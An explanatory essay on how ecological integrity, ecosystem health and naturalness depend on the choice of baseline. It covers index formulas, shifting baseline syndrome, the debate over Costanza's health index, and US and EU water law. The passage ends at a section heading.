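# Specifying ecological integrity and the baseline problem

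## What integrity, health and naturalness mean, and why each needs a baseline

Ecologists, lawmakers and land managers use the terms ecological integrity, ecosystem health and naturalness to judge the condition of an ecosystem. Ecological integrity is the degree to which an ecosystem's composition, structure and processes match those of a stated reference. Ecosystem health describes condition by analogy with the health of an organism. Naturalness can mean either freedom from human influence or likeness to some past state, and people often confuse the two. Applying any of these terms requires a baseline, which is a state, period or projected course against which people measure change. Agencies write baselines into laws, restoration plans and planning rules, so the choice of baseline can decide whether a river counts as polluted or whether a park has to remove a species. People disagree about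 which baseline to use, and ecological data alone do not settle the question.

### One lake, several verdicts

A remote New Zealand lake may have clear water, forested hills around it and plenty of large trout, but the trout are not native. People have introduced trout and salmon into many of the country's lakes and rivers, including some in nearly untouched catchments. Schallenberg, Kelly and colleagues (2011) point out in *Approaches to assessing ecological integrity of New Zealand freshwaters* that these predators can alter the structure and functioning of a freshwater ecosystem, yet many people consider them an important part of it, so much so that environmental law protects them.

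An angler would call this lake healthy, and the usual definition supports that. Schallenberg and colleagues describe health in terms of the stresses on an ecosystem and its ability to keep supplying goods and services, and the word fits places that people have modified and want to go on using. But if the trout have eaten many of the native fish, the lake has lost part of its composition, and therefore some of its integrity, even if the fishing is good. How natural the lake is depends on what naturalness means. Nobody manages it today, which makes it more natural if the word means freedom from human influence, but it is less natural if the word means resemblance to a past state, because its fish are unlike those of two centuries ago.

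If rangers start netting the trout every year and bring back the native species, the lake's integrity and its likeness to the past both increase. Its freedom from human influence decreases, because it now depends on the netting. Its health could rise or fall, depending on whether the fishery was one of the services that mattered. Schallenberg and colleagues cite a similar Māori distinction, in which the state of *mahinga kai*, the food resources of a waterway, could indicate its health, while its *mauri*, or life force, is closer to integrity.

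Even integrity alone has no agreed definition. Schallenberg and colleagues reviewed 18 working definitions and found four recurring components: nativeness, pristineness, diversity and resilience. These can conflict. For example, a lake that gains introduced trout and loses no species becomes more diverse but less native. They call integrity a normative concept, meaning that it rests on human values, and define an ecosystem as having integrity when its parts and their relationships stay close to a reference condition with negligible or minimal human impact. They chose this definition partly because New Zealand's Department of Conservation had focused its freshwater work on natural heritage. They add that leaving social values out of the definition makes assessment more objective. That seems true of the measurement, but it cannot be true of the decision to measure distance from a barely touched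 state, because that decision followed from what the department was trying to conserve.

Some ecologists have tried to avoid using a reference. One approach that Schallenberg and colleagues review uses models of an ecosystem's food web and energy flows to compute its "ascendency", a composite index of its organization and development. This approach needs a lot of data, and managers have shown little interest in it. It would still require a reference, because a manager can interpret a lake's ascendency only by comparing it with a figure for another lake or another year. The medical analogy also depends on a baseline. Doctors can call a body temperature of 39 °C a fever because they have measured the temperatures of many healthy people, but to set a similar baseline for lakes, someone must first decide which lakes are healthy.

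### The form most measures share

Most measures of integrity follow one recipe. Choose some indicators, which are measured quantities that stand for parts of the ecosystem's condition. Set a reference value for each, measure how far the site lies from it, convert the distances to a common scale, weight them and add. Soranno, Wagner and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying regional reference conditions for freshwater ecosystem management*, describe this as the multimetric approach; its best-known member is an index that scores American streams by their fish. In general form:

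**I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where sᵢ = 1 − |xᵢ − rᵢ| / dᵢ**

Here xᵢ is the measured value of indicator i and rᵢ is its reference value. The scale dᵢ is the distance from the reference to the worst value that the index counts, and any site beyond that point scores 0 on that indicator. The weights wᵢ sum to 1, so the index I runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a site that matches its reference on every indicator.

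The lake can serve as an example, with invented numbers:

| Indicator | Measured | Reference | Worst value counted | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native fish species | 6 | 8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| Water clarity (m) | 6 | 10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Phosphorus (µg per litre) | 22 | 10 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| **Index** | | | | | | **0.675** |

Suppose the reference values in the table describe the lake before farming. An agency with no records from that time might take its references from the best lakes left in the district: six native species, seven metres of clarity and 20 micrograms of phosphorus. The same lake on the same day would then score 0.93. Weights also matter, though less in this instance. Keeping the old references but giving clarity half the total weight lowers the index to 0.61. Because the index adds the indicators together,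 clearer water can also offset the loss of a fish species, and the total won't show it.

Soranno and colleagues describe variants from Britain and Australia. These river models use a site's physical characteristics to predict which invertebrates it should hold, then calculate the ratio of the kinds observed to the kinds expected. They don't need hand-set weights, but they still need a reference to define what is expected.

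Ecosystem accounting, the practice of keeping national statistics on ecosystems much as governments do on the economy, has names for these quantities. In the United Nations' *Reference levels and reference condition*, a set of working slides, a reference level is the value of a single variable that statisticians compare with the latest measurement to produce an indicator. It can be a baseline, threshold, limit or benchmark, and can mark the upper or lower end of a range. Each rᵢ in the formula is a reference level. A reference condition is a consistent set of reference levels across several ecosystem types, used to combine indicators into an overall index. For natural ecosystems such as forests and rivers, the set corresponds to the natural state, and for artificial ones, to an existing state.

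### Where the reference values come from

There are five common sources for the reference values, and they differ a good deal in the information they call for.

| Reference | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A past date, such as the last decades before industry | Written records or physical remains old enough to predate the change |
| A past range, the spread of conditions over a chosen period | A long dated series, and a reason for starting and ending it where one does |
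| The best surviving sites in the region | A survey of many comparable sites, with the human disturbance at each |
| A model of the place without people | Measurements from sites with much and little disturbance, plus their natural features |
| A socially agreed goal | An estimate of what management can achieve, and a way of settling whose preferences count |

A past date is often a less definite baseline than it sounds. In *Reference Concepts in Ecosystem Restoration and Environmental Benefits Analysis (EBA)*, a technical note for the US Army Corps of Engineers, Miller, Pruitt and colleagues (2012) judge that historical conditions are probably the most used references in restoration and the least standardized. "Before the disturbance" may mean a few months ago or several centuries ago. Records are scarcer for earlier dates, and the old state may no longer be achievable or sustainable under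 present conditions. Where written records are missing, lake sediment can sometimes help. Soranno and colleagues explain how researchers take a sediment core, identify the fossil diatoms (microscopic algae with glassy shells) at the bottom and the top, and infer the phosphorus level before and after people changed the catchment.

Surviving sites have the advantage that people can observe them directly. Miller and colleagues distinguish two grades that people tend to confuse. A minimally disturbed site has no local human disturbance, though it may be affected by global changes such as climate change. A least-disturbed site is only what they call "the best of what is left". In a heavily farmed region, that could be a drained and fertilized wetland that is less damaged than its neighbours. They advise against using such a site as a reference if it no longer functions.

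A model can help where no good sites remain. In a procedure that Soranno and colleagues call hindcasting, the analyst fits a statistical equation to data from many water bodies, with terms for natural features such as geology and terms for human disturbance, then sets the human terms to zero to predict the value for each lake. This works well when the data include some lakes with little or no disturbance. Otherwise the equation has to extrapolate to conditions that nobody sampled, and the uncertainty is likely to be high. The analyst must also still choose a period, because "without people" doesn't specify how far back the reference state should be. There is also disagreement about whether people belong in the natural state at all, and the United Nations slides note that a natural state need not be one without people.

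An agreed goal is a different kind of baseline. In the Corps note, it is the best attainable condition, meaning the state a site could reach if managers applied every available good practice. That state may not exist anywhere in the landscape. The United Nations slides recommend assessing condition first against objective reference levels, and only afterwards, if at all, against a "target condition" that openly reflects a preference for some use of the ecosystem. They warn that targets are open to political bias and may not suit a national statistics office. Separating targets from reference levels is useful because it stops a government from improving its figures by lowering its ambitions. But the reference is still not neutral, because someone must decide which ecosystems should resemble their past before scoring a forest against its natural state and a city park against its present one.

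### Shifting baseline syndrome

People also choose baselines without noticing. In a one-page essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995), the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as normal the stocks it found at the start of its career and measures later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk, and the smaller stocks become the new normal. The profession can therefore lose track of most of the decline even if every scientist is right about the change in his or her own lifetime. The anecdotes in the title are old stories of large catches, which scientists had tended to leave out of their analyses but which may be some of the only evidence from before the data begin.

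Evidence that fishers do the same came from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over about sixty years. Researchers surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. Old fishers named five times as many once-plentiful species that were now depleted as young fishers did, and four times as many depleted fishing sites. On their best day ever, the old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large predatory fish, as the young ones had on theirs. Longer careers are unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference, although they offer more chances of a record day and would produce some gap even if fish populations were stable. The finding closest to Pauly's claim is that few of the young fishers appreciated that large species had ever been common, although people who remembered this were still alive.

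Photographs are a more reliable record of past fish sizes than memory, and McClenachan (2009) used them in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*. Charter boats in Key West have long hung the day's largest fish on a display board so that passengers can pose with them. McClenachan found archive pictures of 865 such fish from 1956 to 1985 and photographed another 410 in 2007, on boats of the same two companies. Because the boards had not changed in size, she could use them to estimate each fish's length, then convert it to weight. The average trophy fish shrank from 19.9 kg in the late 1950s to 2.3 kg in 2007. Sharks shrank from about two metres long to less than one. Most of the decline came from a shift in species, from large groupers to small snappers, and a significant decline remained after she excluded species that fishers are no longer allowed to land.

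The price of a trip did not fall as the catch shrank. This fits the idea that customers had come to accept the smaller catch as a good day out, but it also fits other explanations, and McClenachan did not measure customers' expectations. Her dates are perhaps more instructive. Earlier research on the same reefs started in 1979 and found several stocks steady at a low level, because much of the loss had already happened. Her series starts in 1956, but people had already fished that coast for centuries.

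Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, distinguished generational from personal amnesia, and later research relies on this distinction. In generational amnesia, people judge by their own experience, and younger people never learn of the earlier state because older people do not pass on what they saw. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change update their idea of normal and come to believe that things were always as they are now. The remedies would differ, since asking older people helps only with generational amnesia. Showing either kind requires data on what people believe and independent data on what happened, and few studies have both. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, reported evidence for the syndrome but noted that there was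 still little of it.

Recent tests give mixed results. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, studied a new district of Harbin, in north-eastern China, where nature had declined and then partly recovered. Official records list 79 fish species in the river in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. After 42 interviews, they surveyed 1,018 people online and checked the answers against those records. Most respondents judged the changes correctly. Length of experience with the place predicted how much people knew, but age did not. There was some personal amnesia, as people who had been present before the recovery tended to report only improvement. The river also shows why the choice of baseline matters, since in 2020 it had 30 more species than in 2000 but 15 fewer than in the 1970s.

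In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (2026), da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues asked residents of two communities in north-eastern Brazil whether ten medicinal trees and shrubs had become scarcer. One community was beside a degraded forest and the other beside a guarded fragment. The researchers expected older residents to report more change than younger ones, especially near the degraded forest, but perceptions were fairly stable across age groups. This is weaker evidence against the syndrome than it seems, because each participant compared the present with their own childhood or first contact with the plant. An 80-year-old and a 25-year-old can both report a decline from very different starting points.

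British evidence challenges the idea of shifting baseline syndrome more directly. *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental …*, a study of how people perceive bird numbers, found no significant effect of experience on estimates of current, maximum or target abundance. Its power analysis suggested that any effect a larger sample revealed would be too small to matter much in practice.

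The longest test concerns weather. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares written Chinese records of wet and dry years in the Yellow River basin, from 1470 to 1900, with reconstructions from tree rings. If chroniclers judged each year against recent memory, the two series should agree better when the tree-ring values are rescored against a moving window of years. Agreement did improve, most of all with windows of 20 to 40 years, about one human generation. The improvement was small. Over the whole period, the rank correlation, where 1 would be perfect agreement, started at 0.19 and rose by about 5 per cent at most. Across separate two-century stretches, the average gain was nearer 20 per cent. This suggests generational forgetting, but it does not measure how people remember forests or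 fish.

Together, these studies show that the syndrome is a real risk but not a universal one. Institutions can shift their baselines even when nobody has forgotten the earlier conditions. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* describes the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea that has changed greatly since the early nineteenth century. In 2012 the British government's conservation advisers based restoration objectives for it on the previous ten years of data, although historical records of the earlier losses exist. References based on the least-disturbed sites can shift in the same way. If an agency resets its reference every decade by surveying its best lakes, and all the lakes are getting worse, the reference declines with them and the scores stay the same.

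### Why a target has to be more exact than a report card

A score of 0.675 on a report card only has to prompt someone to visit the lake, and that person can notice whatever the index omitted. The score must meet different demands when it becomes an optimization target, a quantity that a person, an agency or a machine tries to maximize.

Someone with a budget and instructions to raise the index could dose the lake with aluminium salts, which bind phosphorus and clear the water. If both indicators reached their reference values, the index would rise from 0.675 to 0.875 even if no fish returned. A hatchery could then release the two missing native species a week before each survey. The lake would score a perfect 1, even though the released fish died every winter. The formula leaves out insects, water plants and spawning streams, so losing them wouldn't lower the index, and money for restoring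 them would raise it more if spent on aluminium. The cheapest way to raise the index would be to persuade the agency to adopt the district's best surviving lakes as the reference.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing in the 1970s about monetary policy, where statistical regularities tended to break down once governments used them for control. In lakes that nobody is trying to make score well on the index, clear water, low phosphorus and native fish tend to occur alongside intact insect life and healthy spawning streams, because an undamaged catchment produces all of them. That correlation is the reason three indicators can represent many things that nobody measured. But an optimizer chooses actions for their effect on the three indicators, and the aluminium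 treatment clears the water without repairing the catchment.

A report card has to rank only the lakes found in a survey, but a target has to rank every lake the optimizer could produce, including some that no ecologist has seen. How much harm this difference does depends on the range of available actions and how hard anyone searches through them. A ranger with a small budget and a liking for native fish may do no harm with a crude index. Each extra indicator prevents particular ways of gaming the index, but adds another reference value and another weight to argue over.

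The United Nations slides leave open how a changing climate should affect reference levels. For a report card, the question can wait, because a later edition can correct a misleading grade caused by an outdated reference. But an agency that acts on the index meanwhile keeps spending money to try to maintain the fish species a warming lake had in a colder century.

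## Ecosystem health as a score: the vigor, organization and resilience index

Much of the appeal of ecosystem health is that it would let an agency judge a warming lake by how well it works now rather than by how closely it resembles its colder past. In 1992 the ecological economist Robert Costanza proposed calculating ecosystem health by multiplying an ecosystem's vigor, organization and resilience. In *Ecosystem health and ecological engineering*, Costanza (2012) presented the concept as a way to stop defining healthy by "some arbitrary prior state of the system". Critics attacked both the arithmetic and the assumption that health is a property ecosystems can have.

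### From land sickness to a formula

The American conservationist Aldo Leopold wrote about "land sickness" in the early 1940s, and hoped for a science that could work out how people might occupy land without making it dysfunctional. He expected that science to need a baseline, and suggested wilderness as a "base-datum" for land health.

In 1985 the Canadian researcher David Rapport and two colleagues grouped common signs of damage into an "ecosystem distress syndrome", as a doctor groups symptoms. Rapport (1995), in *Ecosystem Health*, lists the signs on land as fewer species, nutrients leaching from the soil, falling plant productivity, a shift towards exotic species, more disease, wider population swings and smaller dominant organisms. In lakes and coastal waters the signs are the same except that productivity and nutrient levels rise.

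A list of symptoms can warn a manager, but it doesn't rank one lake against another. Costanza looked at what people in many fields meant by a system that functions well, and combined three properties into one number:

**H = V × O × R**

H is health, V is vigor, O is organization and R is resilience. Rapport came to use the same properties, and Rapport, Costanza and McMichael (1998) recommended all three as indicators.

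### Measuring the three factors

Vigor, the system's activity, is the easiest to measure. In an ecosystem it is usually measured as gross primary production, the total energy or carbon that plants and algae capture through photosynthesis. Costanza left vigor in its own units, such as grams of carbon per square metre per year, while organization and resilience run from 0 to 1.

Organization depends on how many kinds of components an ecosystem has and how they exchange material. A count of species misses the exchanges, so Costanza and Mageau (1999), in *What is a healthy ecosystem?*, proposed a measure from information theory called average mutual information. An ecologist first estimates Tᵢⱼ, the amount of food or energy that passes from each component i to each component j, and then calculates:

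**AMI = Σ (Tᵢⱼ / T) × log₂[(Tᵢⱼ × T) / (Lᵢ × Eⱼ)]**

T is the sum of all the flows, Lᵢ is everything that leaves i and Eⱼ is everything that enters j. Suppose two grazers eat a total of 100 units of food a year from two plants. AMI is 1 if each grazer takes 50 units from a plant of its own and 0 if each takes 25 units from each plant, although the species and the total amount of food are the same. A food web of specialists therefore counts as more organized than one of generalists. Estimating the flows in a real ecosystem takes diet studies, tracer experiments or a simulation model.

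Resilience is harder still, because some ecologists use the word to mean the time a system takes to recover from stress, and others use it to mean the largest stress from which the system can recover. Costanza and Mageau divide the largest stress by the recovery time, so a system scores well if it can withstand heavy stress and recover quickly. To avoid pushing a real ecosystem to collapse, they suggest raising the stress step by step in a simulation until the model settles into a different state. The score also depends on what the analyst tracks, since the population of one species might recover in a year while the food web takes ten.

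One advantage of multiplying the factors is that health is zero if any factor is zero, whereas in the weighted sum described earlier, clear water could make up for the loss of a fish species. Costanza and Mageau call a system without vigor, such as ice or rock, "crystallized". A system without organization, such as a pond overgrown with algae after an influx of nutrients, is "eutrophic", and one without resilience is "brittle", a condition that plantations and fish farms approach.

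### A grassland and a pasture with the same score

Away from the extremes, a high value for one factor can still make up for a low value for another. The figures below are invented, and vigor runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the vigor of the most productive grassland in the district.

| | Vigor | Organization | Resilience | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native grassland | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Fertilized pasture | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

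The pasture has fewer species and simpler links between them, but it grows so much grass that the two places get the same health score. If the farmer spreads a little more fertilizer and no more species disappear, the pasture will score higher.

Costanza anticipated something like this, arguing that nutrient pollution is unhealthy because the gain in metabolism is usually more than outweighed by losses of organization and resilience. That may well be true of most polluted lakes, but the formula does not guarantee it. Converting this grassland to pasture raises vigor by 80 per cent, so the product of the other two factors has to fall by more than 44 per cent for the score to drop. Rapport, by contrast, lists a rise in productivity in aquatic ecosystems as itself a symptom of distress.

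### Suter's objections

The best-known critique, *A critique of ecosystem health concepts and indexes* (1993), came a year after the formula. In it, the American ecologist Glenn Suter argued that ecosystems are not organisms and so cannot have an organism's properties, including health. An organism has a boundary, and its parts work together to keep it alive. A doctor can say that a heart is failing because it is fairly clear what a heart does for the body, but it is much less clear what algae do for a lake, or even where the lake's ecosystem ends. Lackey develops the point about boundaries in *Values, Policy, and Ecosystem Health* (2001), arguing that an ecologist draws them to suit a question, such as what is happening to the salmon, so there is no predefined ecosystem whose health can be examined.

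Costanza accepts that ecosystems are not organisms. He replies that both are complex living systems, and that vigor, organization and resilience describe how well any such system functions. This answers the charge that he relied on a false analogy, but it makes the concept so broad that it also covers tumours. A tumour is active, builds its own blood supply and can withstand treatment, yet a doctor would still want to remove it. Showing that a system is vigorous, organized and resilient therefore does not establish that anyone should want to keep it.

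Suter also objected that an index built from unlike quantities has no real meaning. Multiplying grams of carbon by scores for organization and resilience gives a number that does not correspond to anything an ecologist could measure. Lackey quotes Suter's complaint about "unreal properties with imposing names", which Suter thought would make regulation more arbitrary and harder for the public to question.

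Changing the units of vigor, say from grams to kilograms, alters every score by the same proportion and leaves the ranking intact, but moving the zero point of a scale can change the ranking. In the grassland example, suppose a second ecologist sets zero organization at the level of a bare sown field, which the first ecologist had scored at 0.3. On the new scale the grassland's organization is 0.71 and the pasture's is 0.29, so their health scores become 0.32 and 0.21. The two were tied on the first ecologist's scale, and the grassland now scores clearly higher even though neither field has changed.

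Suter's remaining objections concern how managers can use the score. A high value for one factor can hide a low value for another, as the pasture's growth hides its loss of species. He made the same complaint about the fish index for American streams. A single score also doesn't show what is wrong, so a health score of 0.36 could call for less fertilizer, more fire or no action. An agency can avoid both problems by publishing the three factors alongside their product, but managers will then work from the factors, and the product seems to add only a ranking. Suter wanted agencies to drop health as a goal and protect what he called "real, valued properties of actual ecosystems".

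### Communities as organisms, or as overlapping ranges

Suter's first objection draws on a much older argument among plant ecologists. In 1916, Frederic Clements held that a plant community is a kind of organism. He thought it develops through a regular sequence of stages, from bare ground to grasses, shrubs and trees, until it reaches a mature state, the climax, that the regional climate determines. If he was right, ecosystem health is straightforward to define, because the climax is the adult form and a community that cannot reach it is sick.

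Henry Gleason disagreed, arguing most fully in 1926 that each species grows wherever its seeds arrive and conditions suit it. In his view, an apparent community is a set of species whose ranges happen to overlap, and the mixture will be different a few miles away. Clements's view predicts that communities along a mountainside replace one another as blocks, with many species starting and stopping together, while Gleason's predicts that species come and go separately. When Robert Whittaker counted trees along mountain slopes in the United States in the mid-twentieth century, he mostly found the pattern that Gleason's view predicts. Pollen preserved in lake mud later showed that tree species had spread north at different speeds after the last ice age and had formed mixtures that exist nowhere today.

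From the 1970s, ecologists also paid more attention to fire and other disturbances, and came to see many ecosystems as constantly changing. Dewberry (1995), in *Can We Diagnose the Health of Ecosystems?*, describes how this undermined the idea of a normal state, and with it the standard that a judgement of health seemed to need. He thinks ecologists gave up too much. He has a point, because species with overlapping ranges can still affect one another, even if the ecosystem they live in does not resemble an organism. For example, trout in a New Zealand lake eat the native fish.

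Rapport takes a position between Clements and Gleason. He calls ecosystems "feebly" controlled, but says they have enough internal integration for stress to break it down, and that diagnosis requires nothing more. One of his examples is Lake Washington, in Seattle. In 1961 the limnologist W. T. Edmondson suggested that city sewage was the main cause of the lake's excess nutrients. The city diverted the sewage and the water improved dramatically. This worked without anyone having to believe that the lake was an organism, so Rapport's reply answers Suter's first objection. It gives less support to the index, because the diagnosis linked a particular pollutant to a particular change in the water, which is the sort of evidence that Suter preferred to a composite score.

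Dewberry defends the concept of ecosystem health but also objects to the index. He compares diagnosis to the skill of an experienced doctor, who adjusts their sense of what is normal with every patient, and argues that no measurable standard can replace that skill. If he is right, a trained ecologist can recognize an unhealthy stream without being able to write a formula that would let someone else do the same.

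### Value judgements in the language of medicine

The philosopher Dale Jamieson suspected that the medical language served a political purpose. In *Ecosystem Health*, Jamieson (1995) observes that people are more easily moved by facts about the world than by other people's tastes, so anyone with a preference gains by presenting it as a fact. "This forest is diseased" is more persuasive than "I dislike what has happened to this forest". A sick friend can dislike her condition whether or not anyone else does, but an ecosystem has no view of its own condition, so the only preferences involved are those of the people discussing it.

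Jamieson considers the objection that plants, like ecosystems, have no preferences, yet everyone speaks of healthy and diseased plants. He replies that these words carry less weight for plants, since people judge an owner who neglects a sick dog far more harshly than one who neglects a houseplant. A plant is also a single thing, and he doubts that an ecosystem is unified enough to be a patient. He also worries that if environmental problems are treated as illnesses, the public may leave them to "ecodocs", when in his view the causes lie in institutions and ways of life that everybody shares.

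Lackey, then an ecologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, makes a similar charge against his own profession. He calls ecosystem health "normative science", meaning science whose terms have a policy preference built in. His example is a plan to drain a wetland and grow corn. Either the wetland or the cornfield could count as healthy, depending on what society wants from the land, and ecology provides no grounds for treating one as the benchmark. He would prefer that officials stop using the word "health" and say exactly what they propose to do. In another essay, Lackey extends the objection to "degradation" and "improvement", though avoiding those words would make it harder to describe the effects of an oil spill concisely.

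Gillette et al. (2021) help to separate two complaints that are mixed together here. One is that a scientific practice can commit its users to certain values, and the other is that it can make values harder to discuss. Costanza admits the first, saying that some goal always drives environmental decisions and that many people see the normative side of health as an advantage. This doesn't answer the second complaint, because a member of the public who reads that a valley scores 0.36 will probably not realize that the number depends on a value judgement.

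Rapport replies that human health also depends on values, and that medicine looks objective because people broadly agree on them. Jamieson himself supplies evidence that medical judgments depend on values, noting that German doctors treated low blood pressure that American doctors took as a sign of good health. So if depending on values disqualified a concept of health, it would disqualify the medical one too. But nearly everyone agrees that pain and early death are bad, and doctors can usually ask patients what they want. An ecosystem can't be asked, and a farmer and a botanist may want opposite things from the same field.

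Rapport does set a limit, denying that a state is healthy just because society declares it so. His example is a forest that yields timber indefinitely while its wildlife and water quality decline. Within that limit, he says, several conditions may be acceptable, and people's values decide among them. This is a reasonable way to discuss a forest, but the index goes further. Because it multiplies its components, it fixes in advance how much of a gain in one offsets a loss in another. A 10 per cent loss of organization always cancels a gain of about 11 per cent in vigor, even if the people concerned value one more than the other.

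### Whether health can do without a past

Costanza begins his case against historical baselines with Tim Flannery's account of how the first Australians caused the extinction of many large herbivores and replaced closed woodland, which did not burn, with open woodland that they burned almost every year. The open woodland lasted for about 10,000 years. Costanza says that science alone cannot determine which of the two a restorer should aim for. Assessing how well the present woodland functions seems to avoid this choice.

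In practice, interpreting the numbers tends to require a comparison with the past. The Cary Institute, an ecological research centre in New York State, points out that salt marshes are among the most productive plant communities on Earth and often consist of a single species of grass. A low species count there is no cause for alarm. The relevant measure is the change in diversity, which requires a starting point. OzCoasts' *Ecosystem Health* reports that Australia's water quality guidelines define health by comparison with conditions "thought to be normal".

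Costanza and Mageau face the same difficulty. In one version of their assessment, they measure organization by average mutual information and resilience by the redundant pathways in the food web, and look for a balance between the two. The right balance varies by system: estuaries, where conditions change constantly, should lean towards resilience, and the open ocean towards organization. An analyst therefore has to know how much disturbance a system experiences naturally to find its healthy range. When Costanza and Mageau compared six estuaries, the relatively pristine Kromme came out healthier than the polluted Swartkops. This is encouraging, but they explained the positions afterwards from what they already knew about each estuary.

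They also define a healthy system as one that lives out its full expected life span. On this definition, pollution that turns a clear lake green is unhealthy because it ends the clear lake "too soon", even if the lake would have turned green eventually. Judging whether the change came too soon requires a counterfactual baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the pollution.

Resilience is the most problematic of the three measures because a damaged ecosystem can be highly resilient. Once algae take over a shallow lake, they shade out the rooted plants that used to hold the mud in place, and the murky water keeps those plants from returning. To clear the lake, managers may have to cut nutrients far below the level at which it first turned green. The algae recover quickly from most setbacks, so the lake is both productive and resilient, and only a low score for organization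 could mark it as unhealthy. Even that score doesn't help with Rapport's example, the lower Great Lakes of North America, where a fish community of introduced salmon, alewife and smelt now appears to sustain itself. He asks whether this community is healthy and leaves the question open.

A defender of the index could accept that a lake is no less healthy after every native fish has been replaced, if the new fish form an equally vigorous and stable community. Costanza comes close to this view when he writes that healthy ecosystems may be new assemblages of species, provided they do what people want of them. The position is consistent and avoids a historical baseline. Anyone who thinks something has gone wrong in such a lake is using its past as the baseline.

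McShane (2004) argues in *Ecosystem Health* that an ecosystem can be literally healthy, because some structures and functions are good for it, even though people's interests determine how they define the system. Applied to the pasture, her argument implies that people choose the baseline when they define the system. If they define it as "the native grassland", fertilizer has nearly destroyed it, but if they define it as "whatever grows in this field", it has changed and may be doing well.

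### Scoring whole regions from satellite images

For the past decade or so, researchers, many of them in China, have used versions of the index to map the health of cities, provinces and river basins. They usually estimate vigor from the greenness of vegetation in satellite images. They measure organization by how varied and well connected the patches of land cover are. Resilience often comes from a table that assigns each type of land cover a fixed value, higher for forest than for cropland or buildings. The researchers scale each factor from 0 to 1 and multiply the three together. Many then take the cube root, which spreads out the low scores without changing their ranking. Some add a term for the services people receive from the land.

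These maps cover areas that no food-web study could, and they can be repeated every year, but most of Suter's objections still apply. The pattern of patches on a map is little evidence of which species eat which, so organization no longer means what Costanza and Mageau meant by it. If the scale for each factor runs from the worst to the best place in the region, its zero point depends on which places the researchers included, and moving a zero point can change the ranking. A table of resilience values records how experts expect a forest or a field to recover, not observed recoveries. Measuring how fast greenness returns after a drought would be a real improvement, though it would still measure the resilience of whatever is growing there now.

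The index can leave out much of the difference between the grassland and the pasture. A satellite map may well class both as grassland, which gives them the same resilience score, say 0.8. If the fields are similar in size and shape, they may also get the same organization score, say 0.7. Only greenness then separates them, and the pasture scores 0.50 to the grassland's 0.28.

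## River law: the US Clean Water Act, the fish index and Europe's ecological status

In 1972 Congress passed the statute now called the Clean Water Act, which aims to "restore and maintain the chemical, physical, and biological integrity of the Nation's waters". Congress did not define integrity, and the best-known index for measuring it appeared nine years later. The Act does define pollution, as a human alteration of the integrity of water, but that definition relies on the same undefined term.

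In 2000 the European Union took a different approach with its Water Framework Directive, which uses undisturbed conditions as the reference and limits how far a river may depart from them. Under both laws, someone eventually had to specify how many fish a river should have.

### What Congress might have meant

In March 1975 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held a three-day symposium in Washington to clarify the word "integrity". One speaker, R. B. Robie, concluded that integrity, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder". In *An Ecosystem Approach to the Integrity of the Great Lakes* (edited by Edwards and Regier, 1990), Henry Regier and Robert France sorted the speakers' statements into five groups by how much reform each statement called for. Each group also implies a baseline.

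| Group | What the statements asked for | Implied baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Deep reform | An end to all discharge of pollutants | Pristine water |
| Partial reform | Practical steps towards a natural state | Pristine water, as an ideal that most rivers will not reach |
| Incremental advances | Improvements that justify their cost | A condition that serves human uses |
| Holding the line | No further damage unless society accepts it | The present condition |
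| Slowing the retreat | Damage that spreads less quickly | The present rate of decline |

Regier and France classified statements rather than people, which was sensible because some speakers held more than one view. D. F. Squires said that people tacitly assume only pristine waters have integrity, and also that integrity need not mean a return to a previous state. John Cairns defined biological integrity as the community structure and function characteristic of a place "or deemed satisfactory to society". Under the second criterion, a reservoir full of introduced bass could have biological integrity if enough people liked fishing there.

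Under the law before the 1972 Act, officials chose a "best use" for each river and then estimated its assimilative capacity, meaning how much waste it could absorb and still serve that use. R. Outen complained that choosing a best use mostly ratified the damage already done. Thomas Jorling, who had helped to draft the 1972 Act, described the capacity figures as rough numbers that lawyers and engineers negotiated without biologists. The reformers meant the demanding goal of integrity to end this bargaining by setting a standard that did not depend on what people wanted from the river.

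Some of the reformers also preferred to leave the standard vague. The ecologist George Woodwell, whose arguments had encouraged the use of the word "integrity", told the symposium that nobody should dissect the phrase. In a later chapter, Regier and colleagues explained that officials can subvert a detailed prescription, as they had done with "conservation", so reformers may do better with an evocative phrase.

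Karr (1996), in *Ecological Integrity and Ecological Health Are Not the Same*, writes that nearly two decades passed before the Clean Water Act's integrity goal began to enter water protection, largely because nobody had defined benchmarks for it. Agencies went on regulating chemicals that came out of pipes, as though the aim were "crystal-clear, distilled water running down concrete conduits". That left out much of the damage, since a river can meet every chemical limit and still have few fish because a dam holds back its water. A national EPA study of 1984 found that chemical problems had reduced the fishery potential of 56 per cent of degraded stream segments, while altered flow had harmed 67 per cent and damaged habitat had harmed 50 per cent.

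The definition that lasted came from the limnologist David Frey. He told the symposium that water has integrity if it can support a balanced, integrated and adaptive community of organisms, with a composition and diversity comparable to those of the region's natural habitats. James Karr and Daniel Dudley published a close variant in 1981. Under either version, an ecologist could in principle assess integrity by comparing a water's community with those of natural habitats in the region.

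### Twelve measurements of fish

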